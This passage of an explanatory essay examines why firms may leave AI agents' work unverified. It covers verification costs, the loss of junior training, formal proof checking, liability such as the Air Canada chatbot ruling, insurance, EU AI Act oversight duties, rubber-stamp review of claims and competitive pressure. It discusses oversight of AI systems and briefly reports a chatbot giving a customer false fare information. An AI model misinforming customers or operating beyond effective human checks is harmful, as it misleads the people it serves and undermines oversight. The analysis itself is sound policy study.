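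In the **runaway risk zone**, a firm can profit from using an agent whose work it can't afford to check. The tenant reports would fall into this zone, because a review costs $6 but saves the company only $2.80.

Cheaper automation alone doesn't raise the proportion of agents' work that goes unchecked. Suppose agents do 30% of all tasks, and people can afford to verify 40% of the tasks that are easy to automate and 40% of those that are hard to automate. Unverified agent work then makes up 18% of all tasks. If agents take over 60% of tasks, that figure doubles to 36%, but 60% of the agents' work goes unchecked in both cases. This proportion rises only if the newly automated tasks are harder to verify or if people get worse at verifying.

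Catalini and colleagues expect both. They point out that the first widely used AI products produced output people could check in seconds, such as chatbot replies and short pieces of code, while agents now take on longer work with higher stakes.

#### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues expect verification to suffer because people learn to judge work by doing it themselves. Automating entry-level jobs removes this practice, so fewer people gain the experience to become reviewers. They call this the **missing junior loop**. It is a separate problem from existing reviewers losing their skills, because it affects people who never acquire those skills.

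In the simple version of their model, the stock of experience settles at

**S = (practice at work + practice in simulations) / d**

where d is the share of experience lost each year. With one unit of practice a year and a 10% annual loss, the stock is 10. If agents take over 80% of the practice, it falls towards 2. After ten years it is down to about 4.9, so verification costs roughly twice as much at the same wage, and in the end it costs five times as much.

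Training in simulations could replace the lost practice. But Catalini and colleagues warn that it can bring people only up to the current state of knowledge, because software can automate any task it can simulate perfectly.

Individual firms have little reason to solve this problem. A firm that trains a junior pays for years of slower work, and a competitor can then hire the person away. So every firm may stop training juniors and hope to recruit experienced reviewers later. The loss of practice for today's juniors then becomes another harm that firms leave out of their accounts.

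The model's numbers are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't test the model's dynamics against data. It cites evidence of falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with the loop but doesn't show that future reviewers will be worse.

### Does verification have to take human time?

The argument depends on verification continuing to require human time, and recent progress in mathematics shows that this isn't always true. A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, but doesn't have to read the proof.

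In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes using dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, which would take someone three working years to read at 20 pages a day. The agents finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had previously taken 20 person-years.

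Catalini and colleagues partly anticipate this by describing mathematical proofs as "easy verification", because checking an answer can take much less work than understanding how the AI found it. But they still treat human experience as the limit in their formula for the cost to verify. For work with a formal specification, that cost can fall along with the cost of computing.

The work of most agents has no such specification. A proof can show that a program never reads the wrong part of memory, but not that it does what its users need. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair refund or a tactful email. Proving the wrong property would give false comfort. Machine-checked proofs make the runaway risk zone smaller but don't eliminate it, and people must still decide which properties to prove.

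Catalini and colleagues also warn against having AI verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. They assume, but don't measure, that this makes AI checks much worse than human ones. A proof checker avoids the problem because it isn't an AI model. Even an AI check can outperform people, as one did by a wide margin on dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

### Making the firm pay

If a firm pays for more of the harm its agents do, its interest moves closer to society's. A small Canadian case shows how the law can arrange this. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could fly first and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

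In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shifted the loss from the customer to the airline.

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm, but the firm will choose the cheapest way to do so, which need not be putting a person in every chat. If one misled customer in 50 claimed C$812, each error would cost the airline about C$16 in payments on average, too little to justify much human review. The airline could instead fix the chatbot's information, which would also protect the 49 customers who didn't claim.

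The effect of liability depends on how often people recover their losses. If one in ten wrongly rejected tenants recovered the full $3,000, each error would cost the reporting company an average of $700, and the company would still drop the review. If one in five did, the average would be $1,000 and the company would keep the review. Many applicants never learn why a landlord turned them down, so even a generous right to compensation might not be enough to make the company keep it.

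The law also leaves some losses out. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed job or higher rent.

#### What insurers can do

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a bill that a manager sees every year. Suppose the tenant-screening company became liable for the full $3,400 that each error costs and bought insurance against it. A fair premium would be $34 per report without review and $10.20 with it, so a $6 review would cut the premium by $23.80. If the insurer charged the same price either way, the company would gain nothing by reviewing.

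*Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests basing premiums on the chance that a failure leads to harm, because insurers can estimate it from features such as how quickly staff can stop the system. It would also make developers mainly liable for how often the system fails, and the firms that use it mainly liable for how often a failure does harm. Insurers would need good records to do this, but the paper notes that most classifications of AI incidents don't record the level of automation.

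Insurers are still working out how to cover AI. Since 2025, the start-up Armilla has sold insurance through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A firm whose policy excludes this harm must pay for it itself, which should make the firm more careful if it has the money, but victims may get nothing if it doesn't.

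### A legal duty to keep people involved

Governments can also require human oversight directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

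These duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July.

The Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's autonomy, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Having someone who can stop the system may be enough, and such a system could still count as fully autonomous.

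#### When the duty produces only a signature

A legal duty to review decisions can easily produce review in name only if the firm just has to show that somebody signed. The American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims that didn't match its list of accepted treatments for a diagnosis, and its doctors then rejected them in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that these doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments and didn't deny anyone care.

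At 1.2 seconds per claim, doctors would need 100 hours to sign off on all 300,000 claims, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the quick sign-offs would cost $15,000 and real reviews would cost $3.75 million. A firm that can meet its legal duty with the cheaper process has a strong reason to use it, especially if the firm also saves money on each claim it rejects.

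Reviewers may have little influence even when they take their time. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader points out that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. If the AI ranked the candidates, summarised the evidence and set a default, it made much of the decision before anyone approved it. Bader recommends recording how the AI influenced each decision and giving staff a practical way to disagree.

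In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which sells scores to lenders, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

A legal duty is more likely to produce real review if regulators ask for results, for example by requiring firms to report the time spent on each case, how often reviewers overrule the AI and how many planted errors they catch. A reviewer who rarely overrules the AI isn't necessarily negligent, but one who also misses most planted errors isn't providing much oversight.

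### What competition does

Competition can improve safety when customers can tell which providers are safer. A business that uses an agent to prepare its tax returns may pay more for a provider that promises to cover any penalties. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insured results of this kind once liability is enforced, because liability would give them a direct reason to verify their agents' work.

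When buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, competition favours sellers who skip the check. Economists call this a "lemons market", after the bad used cars that buyers can't tell from good ones. Catalini and colleagues expect unaudited agents to crowd out careful ones in such markets. They add that careful firms also produce tools and knowledge that rivals can use without paying, which further weakens the incentive to be careful. In their model, verification disappears if firms bear none of the harm.

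With review, the tenant-screening company's checks and its own losses cost it $7.20 per report. A rival that skips the review pays $4 and can charge less. The landlords who buy the reports may not notice any difference, because the people harmed are applicants they turned away. Even a manager who wanted to protect those applicants might have to drop the review to stay in business.

Liability that applies to every firm can reverse this. If each error cost the company that made it $1,000, an unreviewed report would cost $10 in expected losses and a reviewed one $9, including the review. The company that reviews its reports could then charge less than its rival.
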